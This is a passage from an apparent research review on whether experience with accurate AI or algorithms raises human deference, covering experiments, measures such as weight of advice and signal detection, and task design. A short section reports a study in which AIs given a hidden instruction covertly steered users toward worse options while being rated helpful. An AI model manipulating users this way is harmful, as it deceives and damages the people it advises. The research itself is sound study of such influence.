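| 3: one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
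| 3: one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, participants saw the right answer after each conversation, and they deferred more to an assistant that had always been right than to one that had always been wrong. But on the fifth question, where they had little confidence in their own answer, 61% switched to the answer of an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

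Experiment 2 was identical except that participants never saw the right answers, and the effect of the assistant's track record disappeared. An assistant that had been wrong in every previous conversation persuaded 89% of participants, compared with 90% for one that had always been right.

The first two experiments took place at different times, and both ended on a question that participants were unsure about. Experiment 3 fixed both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the right answers or not, and for the last round they chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen the right answers, 67% switched after the assistant had a perfect record and 21% after it had a uniformly bad one. Among those who had not seen them, 38%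 switched after a perfect record and 48% after a bad one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35).

Participants without feedback could sometimes recognise bad advice. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the assistant had any record, it persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. In Experiment 2, people with the always-wrong assistant also rated its mistakes as more frequent afterwards (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than people with the always-right assistant did (3.0). But participants seem to have rejected particular answers without becoming more sceptical of the assistant.

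These results limit the hypothesis more than any others. If people never learn that an algorithm's record is good, the record cannot make them defer more. The caseworker may find out what happened to the files she investigates, but she usually hears nothing more about the files she approves. Good experience can therefore have an effect only if people get feedback, so an experiment has to control feedback as carefully as accuracy.

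Experiment 3 also provides some of the best evidence for the worrying part of the hypothesis. Seeing confirmation that the assistant had been right seems to have made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong. After four conversations with an assistant that was always right, 67% of the participants who had seen the right answers gave up a correct and confident answer for a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had the same conversations without seeing the right answers.

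Self-doubt may explain part of that gap, because everyone who saw the right answers also learned that they had been confidently wrong on two of the four earlier questions. It cannot explain the gap between 67% and 21%, since people with the always-wrong assistant learned the same thing about themselves. The assistant's record therefore mattered, but this comparison does not show whether deference rose after good experience or only fell after bad experience.

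### Does deference rise, or does it start high?

Jones and colleagues designed only Experiment 4 to test whether deference rises with experience. They compared how often participants switched when the adviser disagreed with them in a first conversation and in the fifth, after the adviser had been right in every earlier conversation. The share who switched went from 83% to 90% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 51% for human advisers, and neither change was significant. People already deferred to the AI readily in first conversations, which left little room for an increase.

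This comparison probably understates the growth, because the adviser was arguing for the right answer in 80% of the first conversations but in only about half of the last ones. Jones and colleagues therefore added an unplanned comparison using only first conversations in which the adviser was as likely to be right as wrong. Deference to GPT-5 then rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), while deference to humans again went from 50% to 51%. When they used all the first conversations and adjusted statistically for whether the adviser was right, the rise for GPT-5 was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). The evidence for a rise is therefore weak.

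The experiment comes closest to testing whether deference to an algorithm grows more than deference to an equally good human. A perfect record, compared with a mixed one, increased deference to GPT-5 much more than deference to human advisers (p = 0.002 for the difference). But the human advisers matched GPT-5 only in their record. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A participant could reasonably conclude that a human adviser had been right by luck. About half of the participants with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, so the labels did not cleanly separate the groups.

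The one-line hint is most like the caseworker's score because it offers no arguments. Participants who saw the right answers followed the wrong hint in 25% of cases after four correct hints and in 6% after four incorrect ones. An adviser's track record appears to matter even when the adviser cannot build rapport or argue, but people defer much less to such an adviser. Each of the four experiments had only five rounds, and participants earned nothing for being right. Higher stakes or months of use could change the results in either direction.

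### When agreement stands in for the right answers

People who never see the right answers can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. Whether this helps depends on how good they are at the task themselves. If a person is right with probability a and an algorithm with probability r, and their mistakes are independent, then on a question with two options they agree with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

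The caseworker is right on 75% of files when she works alone. She would agree with a 95% accurate algorithm on 72.5% of files and with an 80% accurate one on 65%. This difference could let her tell the two apart without any feedback, but she would need a careful tally of about 300 files to do so reliably. Someone who is right only half the time would agree with both algorithms on 50% of files, and so could not tell them apart this way.

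This may be one reason why the participants in Experiment 2 didn't learn. They had answered 49% of the original questions correctly, and Jones and colleagues had arranged for the assistant to agree with them in exactly two of the first four conversations, however accurate it was. The participants therefore couldn't use agreement to judge the assistant's accuracy. In ordinary use, a person with some skill could learn at least a little from whether the assistant agreed with them, so the experiment may exaggerate how little people can learn without feedback.

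Agreement with an adviser can also mislead people into trusting it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) compared an adviser that shared the participant's bias with one that had the opposite bias and one that had none. Without feedback, participants gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser that shared their bias, significantly above the unbiased one. With feedback, the order reversed, and the adviser with the opposite bias got the highest ratings. Each group had only about two dozen people. A caseworker who tends to suspect the same applicants as the algorithm could still come to trust it because of mistakes they both make.

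### How people punish and forgive errors

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned a model after watching it make mistakes, but their experiments measured only a single choice. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) followed 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from an algorithm or a human. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's less than the human's, and most of the change came early. In a forecasting experiment with 87 people, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) found that one bad piece of advice did not immediately reduce people's use of an algorithm's advice more than their use of a human's, and that their use of the algorithm's advice then recovered faster.

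These findings can both be right, because the two experiments presented different evidence. An adviser that is inaccurate day after day should lose influence, but an otherwise good adviser should lose little after one mistake. The second case is more relevant to the hypothesis, because an accurate algorithm still makes occasional mistakes. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* also reports that people grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became familiar with it, and warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

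*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* found that people learned to prefer whichever adviser pointed them to the option that was better most of the time, even if that option was worse on average. Its five studies had 1,351 participants, who repeatedly chose between lotteries whose odds they did not know. In four of the studies, they had advice from a human and an algorithm that sometimes disagreed. What they learned often overturned their initial preference for one type of adviser.

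Suppose an adviser's choice earns 1 point more than the alternative in nine rounds out of ten and 20 points less in the tenth. Following the adviser loses an average of 1.1 points a round, yet the adviser usually looks right. People could come to prefer an algorithm in the same way if it handles routine benefit files well but occasionally makes very damaging mistakes. The studies are also evidence against the idea that people respond differently to an algorithm's track record than to a human's, since participants came to prefer humans and algorithms for the same reason.

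### Does using AI lead to more use?

Repetition could increase reliance even if people learn nothing about accuracy. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in the last of the three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which had 2,691 participants across all three. They randomly assigned people to do two simple tasks either alone or with a chatbot, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot for two more. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

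In the second study, easy tasks took longer with the chatbot (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds), partly because writing a prompt could take longer than doing the task. Yet in the third study, people who had just used the chatbot were less likely than others to think that they would be faster alone, so experience had made their beliefs about speed less accurate. The extra use may still have been sensible because the work took less mental effort. Across the easy and harder tasks of the second study, people rated their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and 2.36 without it.

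The study shows that using a chatbot a little can lead people to use it more, which fits the habit explanation. It does not show that the chatbot's good performance caused this, because Yu and colleagues did not compare a good chatbot with a poor one. They also did not measure deference, since someone who asks a chatbot to add 27 and 56 has not overruled their own judgement.

### Does unaided ability fall?

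Using AI can make people worse at solving problems on their own within a quarter of an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants fraction problems. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems.

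Liu and colleagues analysed 305 people in their first experiment. Those who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the last problems, while those who had never had it solved 74%. Much of this difference may be an artefact of excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak solvers from the unaided group but kept weak solvers who had got their answers from the AI.

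A repeat of the experiment with 585 people based exclusions on a test given before the AI appeared. The difference shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%) but remained significant (p = 0.019). A drop of that size would be enough to make the caseworker side with the algorithm sooner.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had done equally well on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

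It is also unclear whether participants lost skill or willingness to try. They earned nothing for correct answers and could skip any problem. In the first experiment, those who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the last problems, compared with 11% in the unaided group, but in the second the difference was small and not significant. The unaided group had also just practised on a full set of similar problems. A 15-minute experiment can show how missed practice and a sudden loss of help affect performance, but it provides little evidence about skills that a professional has built up over years. The experiments also did not measure later deference, because the AI was no longer available.

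### A case of falling deference

Repeated advice can also make people less receptive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The AI advised some participants on every decision and withheld its advice from others on two of the eight.

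Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, those who received AI advice every time accepted it less often in later cases when their own first answer was wrong. Their acceptance rate fell from 56.7% in early cases to 41.4% in later ones, though this fall could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The rate did not fall among those who received advice only some of the time. In the later cases it was 67.2%, significantly higher than in the group that always received advice (p = 0.013).

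Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the fall to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Confident participants reported less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed between the groups in the last two decisions.

Another possibility is that confident people thought the AI was making mistakes. In two of the middle rounds, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option to participants who had already chosen a good one. Someone who knew their choice was good might have seen this as a mistake. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people accepted less advice later if the AI had disagreed with them more often, but with so few confident participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

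The result is evidence against the idea that repetition alone makes everyone more deferential. It does not refute the hypothesis that repeated experience with accurate algorithms increases deference, because the participants could not tell that the advice was good. It also shows why an experiment should record how expert people think they are before they see any advice, since a rise in deference among some participants could cancel out a fall among others.

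### Which claims the experiments bear on

The table sorts the evidence by the four claims in the hypothesis. It leaves out the experiments by Liu and colleagues because they test a competing explanation, declining skill, and don't directly test any of the claims.

| Claim | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises | Stated trust in an accurate AI rose over 20 legal cases (*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*) | Trust stayed flat while an aid improved from 50% to 100% (Holland and colleagues; Holland and Neyedli) |
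| Deference rises | Deference to GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90% on an unplanned comparison (Jones and colleagues) | The planned comparison found no significant rise, and acceptance seemed to fall among confident people (Wolczynski and colleagues) |
| Good performance is the cause | People who saw the right answers deferred more to an AI with a better record (Jones and colleagues) | The record had no effect without the right answers, and use led to more use without any saving of time (Yu and colleagues) |
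| The rise is larger than for an equally good human | A perfect record helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers (Jones and colleagues) | The humans argued less well, and in the lottery studies people came to prefer either kind of adviser for the same reason |

Very few of these experiments measured whether people follow wrong advice after long experience with accurate advice. Wolczynski and colleagues never gave wrong advice, and Holland and colleagues did not separate wrong advice from right advice. One experiment in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* compared early and late errors in a series of legal cases. Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues is the clearest test, because participants had confidently given the right answer before the AI argued against it. But they had first had just four conversations with an accurate assistant, which would total about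 five minutes at the 1.2-minute average from Experiment 1, which used the same format.

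## Measuring trust and deference separately

The first two claims, that trust rises and that deference rises, need to be tested with different measures. Some common ways of analysing decisions also produce evidence of influence where there is none.

### Asking people

A trust questionnaire is the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate how dependable or useful they find the system, before and after working with it. Of the 22 papers on appropriate reliance in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 included ratings of some kind. But ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. Because this correlation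 compares different people, it also does not show that someone whose trust rises over six months will defer more by the end.

People can also be influenced by an adviser without their ratings of it showing this. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These AIs raised the odds of preferring that option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of the people who had consulted one called it helpful. Helpfulness is not quite the same as trust, but a study that collected only helpfulness ratings would have missed the change in preferences.

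A forecast is more informative than a rating because the researcher can compare it with the algorithm's actual record. The researcher asks how likely the algorithm is to be right next time, on a scale from 0 to 100. However, people often repeat their previous answer. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 such forecasts from 240 people, who each did ten trials in each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On every trial, participants saw whether the AI had been right and then gave a new forecast, which was the same as the previous one in 67.3% of cases.

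On average, people's beliefs moved about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark required. The slope, which is the number of points that forecasts moved for each point the benchmark moved, was 0.494 overall (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.586) and 0.949 (0.831 to 1.081) among the forecasts that moved at all. The overall slope combines many forecasts that did not move with a smaller number that moved about as far as the benchmark, so it does not mean that people consistently updated halfway.

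Rounding alone can make steady learning look intermittent, so these results don't show that people learn almost perfectly a third of the time and not at all otherwise. Suppose the caseworker's belief follows the benchmark exactly, starting at 60% and held as firmly as ten cases, but she reports only multiples of ten. Over five successes her belief rises to 64%, 67%, 69%, 71% and 73%, and she reports 60, 70, 70, 70 and 70. Only the second report moves, by 10 points when the benchmark calls for 3. She learned the right amount every time, but an analyst would see inertia on four trials and a large overreaction on the other. Selecting the reports that moved means selecting them by their outcome, which is why Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.949 as a description of the data and not as a rate of learning.

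Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Some participants never changed their forecast within a task in all 30 trials. Their forecasts differed from the feedback by about 44 points on average, as other participants' did, but by the end of a task their forecasts were off by 30 points, compared with 21 for everyone else. Either they had not learned from the feedback or they had not bothered to report what they had learned, and the data don't show which.

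A designer can make the second possibility less likely by asking less often and paying for accuracy. For example, after every block of twenty cases, participants could estimate how many of the next twenty scores will be right and how many they would get right alone. A drop in the second estimate would show that participants had lost confidence in their own judgment.

### Why agreement is a bad measure

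One behavioural measure is how often people's decisions match the algorithm's. Eight of the 22 papers in the review reported it, usually with other measures. People who are often right will often agree with an accurate algorithm even if they ignore its advice. In a task with two options and independent mistakes, a person who is right on 70% of cases agrees with a 70% accurate algorithm on 58% of them and with a 90% accurate one on 66%. A researcher who gave one group of such people the weaker algorithm and another the stronger one would find agreement 8 points higher in the second group, even if nobody in either group used the advice.

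A study of experience has a further problem, because people get better at the task with practice. If a person's own accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, her agreement with the 90% accurate algorithm rises from 66% to 74%. On a chart of agreement over time, this would look just like growing deference.

One remedy is to estimate how often people would have agreed with the advice without seeing it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians received an AI's advice on all but one randomly chosen case, so the researchers could test whether clinicians' decisions matched the advice more often when they saw it. In a longer experiment, the decisions made without advice have to come from the same stage of practice as those made with it. Otherwise, improvement in people's own skill would again be mistaken for the advice's influence.

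### Letting people answer first

The usual remedy is to have each person decide each case twice, first without the advice and then after seeing it. Twenty of the 22 papers used this procedure.

For numerical estimates, it yields the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the caseworker first puts an applicant's undeclared income at 40 euros a week, the algorithm's figure is 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. She has moved three quarters of the way. Whether that was too far depends on how good the two estimates were. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

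own variance / (own variance + advice variance),

so 0.75 is right for someone whose errors have three times the variance of the algorithm's. A weight that rises with experience may therefore mean that people have discovered how accurate the advice is.

The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice. When the two are close, small changes give extreme weights. For example, someone who goes from 58 to 63 after advice of 60 gets a weight of 2.5. Researchers have to decide how to handle these cases before collecting data. The average weight also doesn't show whether anyone deferred completely, because an average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it.

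For decisions between options, the simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the algorithm's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements, because a person who already agrees with the advice gives no clear sign of relying on it. The colour experiments by Holland and colleagues illustrated a weakness of the switch fraction. It rises when the algorithm gets better, even if people respond to right and wrong advice just as before.

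Schemmer and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by splitting the disagreements in two. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines their two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often the person ended up right when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she stayed right when she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the caseworker judges 100 files. Her initial judgement is right on 75, the algorithm is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. On 20 files she is initially wrong and the algorithm is right. She switches to its answer on 14 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.70. On 15 files she is initially right and the algorithm is wrong. She keeps her answer on 9 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 0.60. Because there are only two options, she and the algorithm agree on the remaining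 65 files, which count towards neither ratio.

A study has to report both ratios, because a general readiness to follow advice raises one and lowers the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this pattern for explanations that included examples. Participants who saw them corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw feature-based explanations, but gave up more right answers than people who saw no explanation.

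Measuring relative self-reliance also takes many cases if the algorithm is good. With a 95% accurate algorithm, a person would give a right first answer and then get wrong advice on only about four files in 100, too few to measure any one person's behaviour. The practical reason for planting errors is to create more of these cases.

Having participants answer before they see the algorithm's score also has drawbacks. In the benefits office, the caseworker often sees the score before she has formed a view. A participant who must answer first has to do some thinking that the caseworker can skip, and she may then defend her answer because she has already given it. Or she may learn that the first answer doesn't count and start typing in anything, in which case her disagreements with the algorithm and her switches to its answer don't reflect her judgment. Paying for the first answer as well as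 the last makes careless first answers less likely.

### Readiness to follow and ability to tell

Two people can defer more after experience for opposite reasons. One has become readier to follow any advice, and the other has got better at telling when the advice is right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, has a number for each. Let H be the share of disagreements with right advice in which the person switches, and F the share with wrong advice. Then

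sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the person separates right from wrong advice better. A lower c means that she follows advice more readily, whatever its quality. H is the relative AI reliance, and in a task with two options F is 1 minus the relative self-reliance.

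| Caseworker | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Six months later, if she is readier to follow | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Six months later, if she is better at telling | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 |

Both later caseworkers follow more of the right advice, and a researcher who measured only that would give them the same score. But one now accepts 60% of the wrong advice on cases she had first judged correctly, while the other accepts only 25%. Learning where the algorithm fails should raise d′, while habit and complacency should mostly lower c.

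A fall in c can help or harm, depending partly on how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose the caseworker who has only become readier to follow the algorithm makes the right initial judgement on 75% of files. If the algorithm is 95% accurate, this change produces about 28 more correct decisions per 1,000 files than in her first week, because the algorithm is right in most of the cases where they disagree. If it is 80% accurate, there is no gain, and if it is 75% accurate, she makes about 9 more mistakes per 1,000 files.

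*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the distinction can change the interpretation of a result. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The test could still have missed a small benefit of that kind.

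The formulas fail when someone follows all or none of the advice in a category, because z is then infinite. This will happen often if each person sees only a handful of wrong-advice cases. A statistical model that pools data across people, while letting d′ and c vary by person, handles this better than separate calculations for each person.

### Effort

People defer for reasons that their decisions alone don't reveal, and measuring effort can help separate those reasons. Time per case is easy to record but hard to interpret, because people get faster at any task they practise. If the caseworker's time falls from six minutes to three on files with a score, and from six to four on files without one, the score accounts for only one of the three minutes saved. Even that minute could come from using the score better, such as by going straight to the page that usually matters.

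A log of the documents participants open is more specific. If the payslips that contradict the score are in an attachment, the log distinguishes participants who opened it and followed the score anyway from those who never opened it, which is a different problem. The log cannot show whether participants read what they opened, and those who know about it may open everything.

People's comments and questions as they work can show how they use an algorithm's output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who talked through their reasoning while working on a data-science hiring test with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work on a computer. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, and they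 got less done. Counting only finished tasks would therefore have favored the people more likely to produce invalid solutions. Talking aloud probably makes people more careful, so it suits a small companion study better than the main experiment.

### When neither answer is wrong

All the measures of reliance on right and wrong advice need a correct answer, but much professional advice concerns choices that have none. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial from the AI company Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured influence on such a choice. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, to use an AI coding agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. Each had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend or end an advisory programme for farms.

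Before making the final recommendation, participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists them in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each participant and each decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined the option for which the agent would make the best honest case. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

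The coin flip solves the agreement problem. If a participant would choose option A with probability q whatever the agent favours, her chance of matching the coin flip is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

however strong her own preference is. Any departure from 50% is therefore the agent's influence. Participants matched it on 86% of the four analytical decisions. In other words, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

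Not all of this was deference in the strict sense. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view yet. The decisions on which participants had already taken a side provide stricter evidence. When the agent disagreed with that side, participants switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

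The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendations may still have depended on the coin flips. In an exploratory analysis, the flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Participants' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Trust in AI did not help to identify who would be influenced either. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither trust in AI nor research experience reliably reduced the effect, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Checking the analyses for mistakes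 would also make the influence harder to spot, because only 6% of those done with the AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The analyses done with the AI were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes rather than 90.

The trial has limits that matter here. Herdağdelen and colleagues instructed the agent to take a side, and the participants knew the methods but not agriculture. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Each person worked for about an hour, so the 86% describes people early in their experience with this agent on this kind of task.

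Repeating the coin flip would turn the method into a test of experience. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) offers a model. After every practice session, psychotherapy students received one of four review activities at random, with equal probability and regardless of what they had received before. A researcher could flip a new coin for every decision in, say, ten sessions and calculate the agent's influence in each session t:

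E(t) = P(chooses A | agent favours A) − P(chooses A | agent favours B).

If E(10) is larger than E(1), the agent's influence has grown. Each flip is independent of the past, so the two groups in session 10 have similar histories on average, and comparing them is still fair.

An influence of 72 points in the first session leaves at most 28 for growth, so the agent should state its preference briefly in every session, including the first, instead of arguing for it at length. Each session needs new decisions, because participants will become suspicious if the agent prefers yield per hectare in one session and dismisses it in another. The order of the decisions should vary between participants, or session 10 may contain the ones experts care least about. Everyone should complete the same number of sessions. In the psychotherapy class, students started sessions when they liked, so the later sessions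 would over-represent the keenest students. Even a clear rise in influence would not show that the agent's good performance had caused it, because the coin flips don't vary that performance.

### One primary measure

A study that collects all these measures and reports whichever moved is likely to find an effect by chance, so the researcher should choose one in advance. The best measure for this hypothesis is how often people follow wrong advice when they can see contrary evidence. The experimenter gives some files a false score of 9, shows both copies of the duplicated payslip on the screen, and records the share of these files that the participant marks.

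This measure comes closest to the harm that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had in mind. It also separates the explanations better than most alternatives, since someone who had only learned from the algorithm's record should hardly change how they decide clear cases. The experimenter also decides which files count, whereas relative self-reliance counts a file only if the participant's first answer was right, so its set of files changes as people gain or lose skill.

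The measure still needs a baseline, because some people would mark the file without seeing a score. If 10% do so unaided and 30% do so with the false score, the advice accounts for 20 percentage points. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, measures the effect of advice by comparing accuracy on wrong-advice cases before and after people see it. Final accuracy alone can hide differences in vulnerability. If two people both end at 56%, but one began at 80% and the other at 60%, the first lost 24 points to the bad advice and the second only 4.

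People who reject all advice get a perfect score on this measure. Liu found a version of this problem in data on judgements about art, where participants who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Researchers therefore have to report, alongside the primary result, what share of the correct advice people follow.

The other gap comes from showing participants the evidence for each planted error. This makes it easy to establish that a mistake was avoidable, but it doesn't test whether participants would have looked for the evidence themselves. A caseworker who has stopped opening attachments could still catch as many errors as before if both payslips are already on her screen. For some of the planted errors, the evidence should therefore be one click away, and the experiment should log who opens it.

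## Building the task: accuracy, feedback and planted errors

An experimenter can turn the caseworker's job into a task in which participants read short files on fictional applicants, each with a score, and decide whether to investigate or approve. Any design choice can spoil the test, but most bad choices can be detected in the data.

### Choosing the cases

Most files should be hard enough that people want help. Files with a false score need evidence, such as the duplicated payslip, that makes the correct answer clear to anyone who reads it. Some equally clear files should have correct scores, or participants will learn that clear evidence means the score is false.

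Experimenters can only learn how hard a file is by testing it on people who see no score. Jones and colleagues first tested their 30 questions on 90 students, who got 47% right on average, no better than guessing between the two options. Individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. Questions this hard suited a study of persuasion, but they would not work for a study of overreliance, because people who follow an algorithm when they would otherwise have guessed are not ignoring any evidence. For the benefits task, ordinary files might be ones that about 75% of people judge correctly without a score, and clear files ones that at least 90% do.

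If the files are too easy, hardly anyone in any group will follow a score that contradicts them. If the evidence is too obscure, people who never saw a score will get the "clear" files wrong too. Liu reanalysed two experiments, on art and on skin conditions, in which participants were right on only about 51% of the wrong-advice cases before they saw any advice.

Instead of inventing mistakes, an experimenter can use ones that a real algorithm made. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) ran an image classifier on 1,200 distorted photographs, each already labelled by six people. They picked ten photographs on which people did better, ten on which the classifier did better and ten on which they did about equally well. This method needs no made-up advice, but the experimenter can't control which mistakes the algorithm makes and may not find enough that contradict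 evidence in plain view.

### How accurate, and whether to say so

Whether people have reason to defer to an algorithm depends on how much more accurate it is than they are. If participants are right on 75% of files and their mistakes are independent of the algorithm's, a 95% accurate algorithm is right in 86% of disagreements and a 75% accurate one in half. People therefore have good reason to defer only to the first. Over 120 files, these algorithms would make about 6 and 30 mistakes, a difference people can notice. Algorithms with 95% and 90% accuracy would make about 6 and 12, and a null result might only mean that nobody could tell them apart. Participants' forecasts of the algorithm's accuracy would show whether this had happened. If both groups expect the same accuracy after 120 files, the experiment has not led them to see one algorithm as more accurate than the other.

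Even obvious differences in accuracy may have only modest effects. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. A drop of 40 percentage points in observed accuracy thus lowered the average bid by 6 cents, although bids also depended on how well people thought they could instruct the AI.

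Participants who are told the score's accuracy have less to learn from experience. If the caseworker reads that the score is 95% accurate and believes it as firmly as if she had seen a hundred cases, then working through 120 files in which it is right 95% of the time will not change her estimate. Her deference would be high from the first block and stay there, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that experience has no effect.

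People do not always absorb such announcements, however. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from 160 photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants alone were right 61.8% of the time, and the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Half the participants were told that the AI was about 76% accurate. Afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 68.2% on average, compared with 67.0% among those who were told nothing. The two groups also used the advice in much the same way. Announcing 95% accuracy might have more effect, because that figure is further from what people assume. To test this hypothesis, it is safer to tell participants only that the score is sometimes wrong, and to ask them for a forecast before the first file.

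### A human adviser with the same record

Testing the fourth claim, that deference grows more with an algorithm than with an equally good human, requires a human adviser who differs from the algorithm only in being human. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the human advisers had the same record as the AI but argued less well. An experiment can avoid this difference by giving only a score as advice. All participants can see the same scores on the same files, including the same mistakes, while half read that an algorithm produced the scores and half read that a consultant did.

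Both labels can be true if a consultant scores a large pool of files in advance and the experimenter keeps only those on which the consultant and the algorithm agree. Participants may still doubt the labels, so the experimenter should ask about this at the end. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), 44 of 236 participants (18.6%) said they had doubted whether their group consisted of the people or AI players described to them. Excluding them did not change the main findings. If doubts are much more common under one label, the comparison between the labels is weak.

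### Whether people answer first

Requiring participants to decide before they see the score may hide complacency, because even a caseworker who would have stopped reading after a hundred files has to keep reading.

The main task should therefore show the score together with the file, as the office does. People who judge the same files without a score can supply the baseline. The experimenter can still ask for a first answer on a random fifth of the files, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that only disagreements reveal reliance. A participant who is right on 75% of files would disagree with a 95% accurate algorithm on only six or seven of those 24 files. If first answers become less accurate over the session while final answers do not, participants have stopped taking the first answer seriously.

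### Which feedback, and which hypothesis

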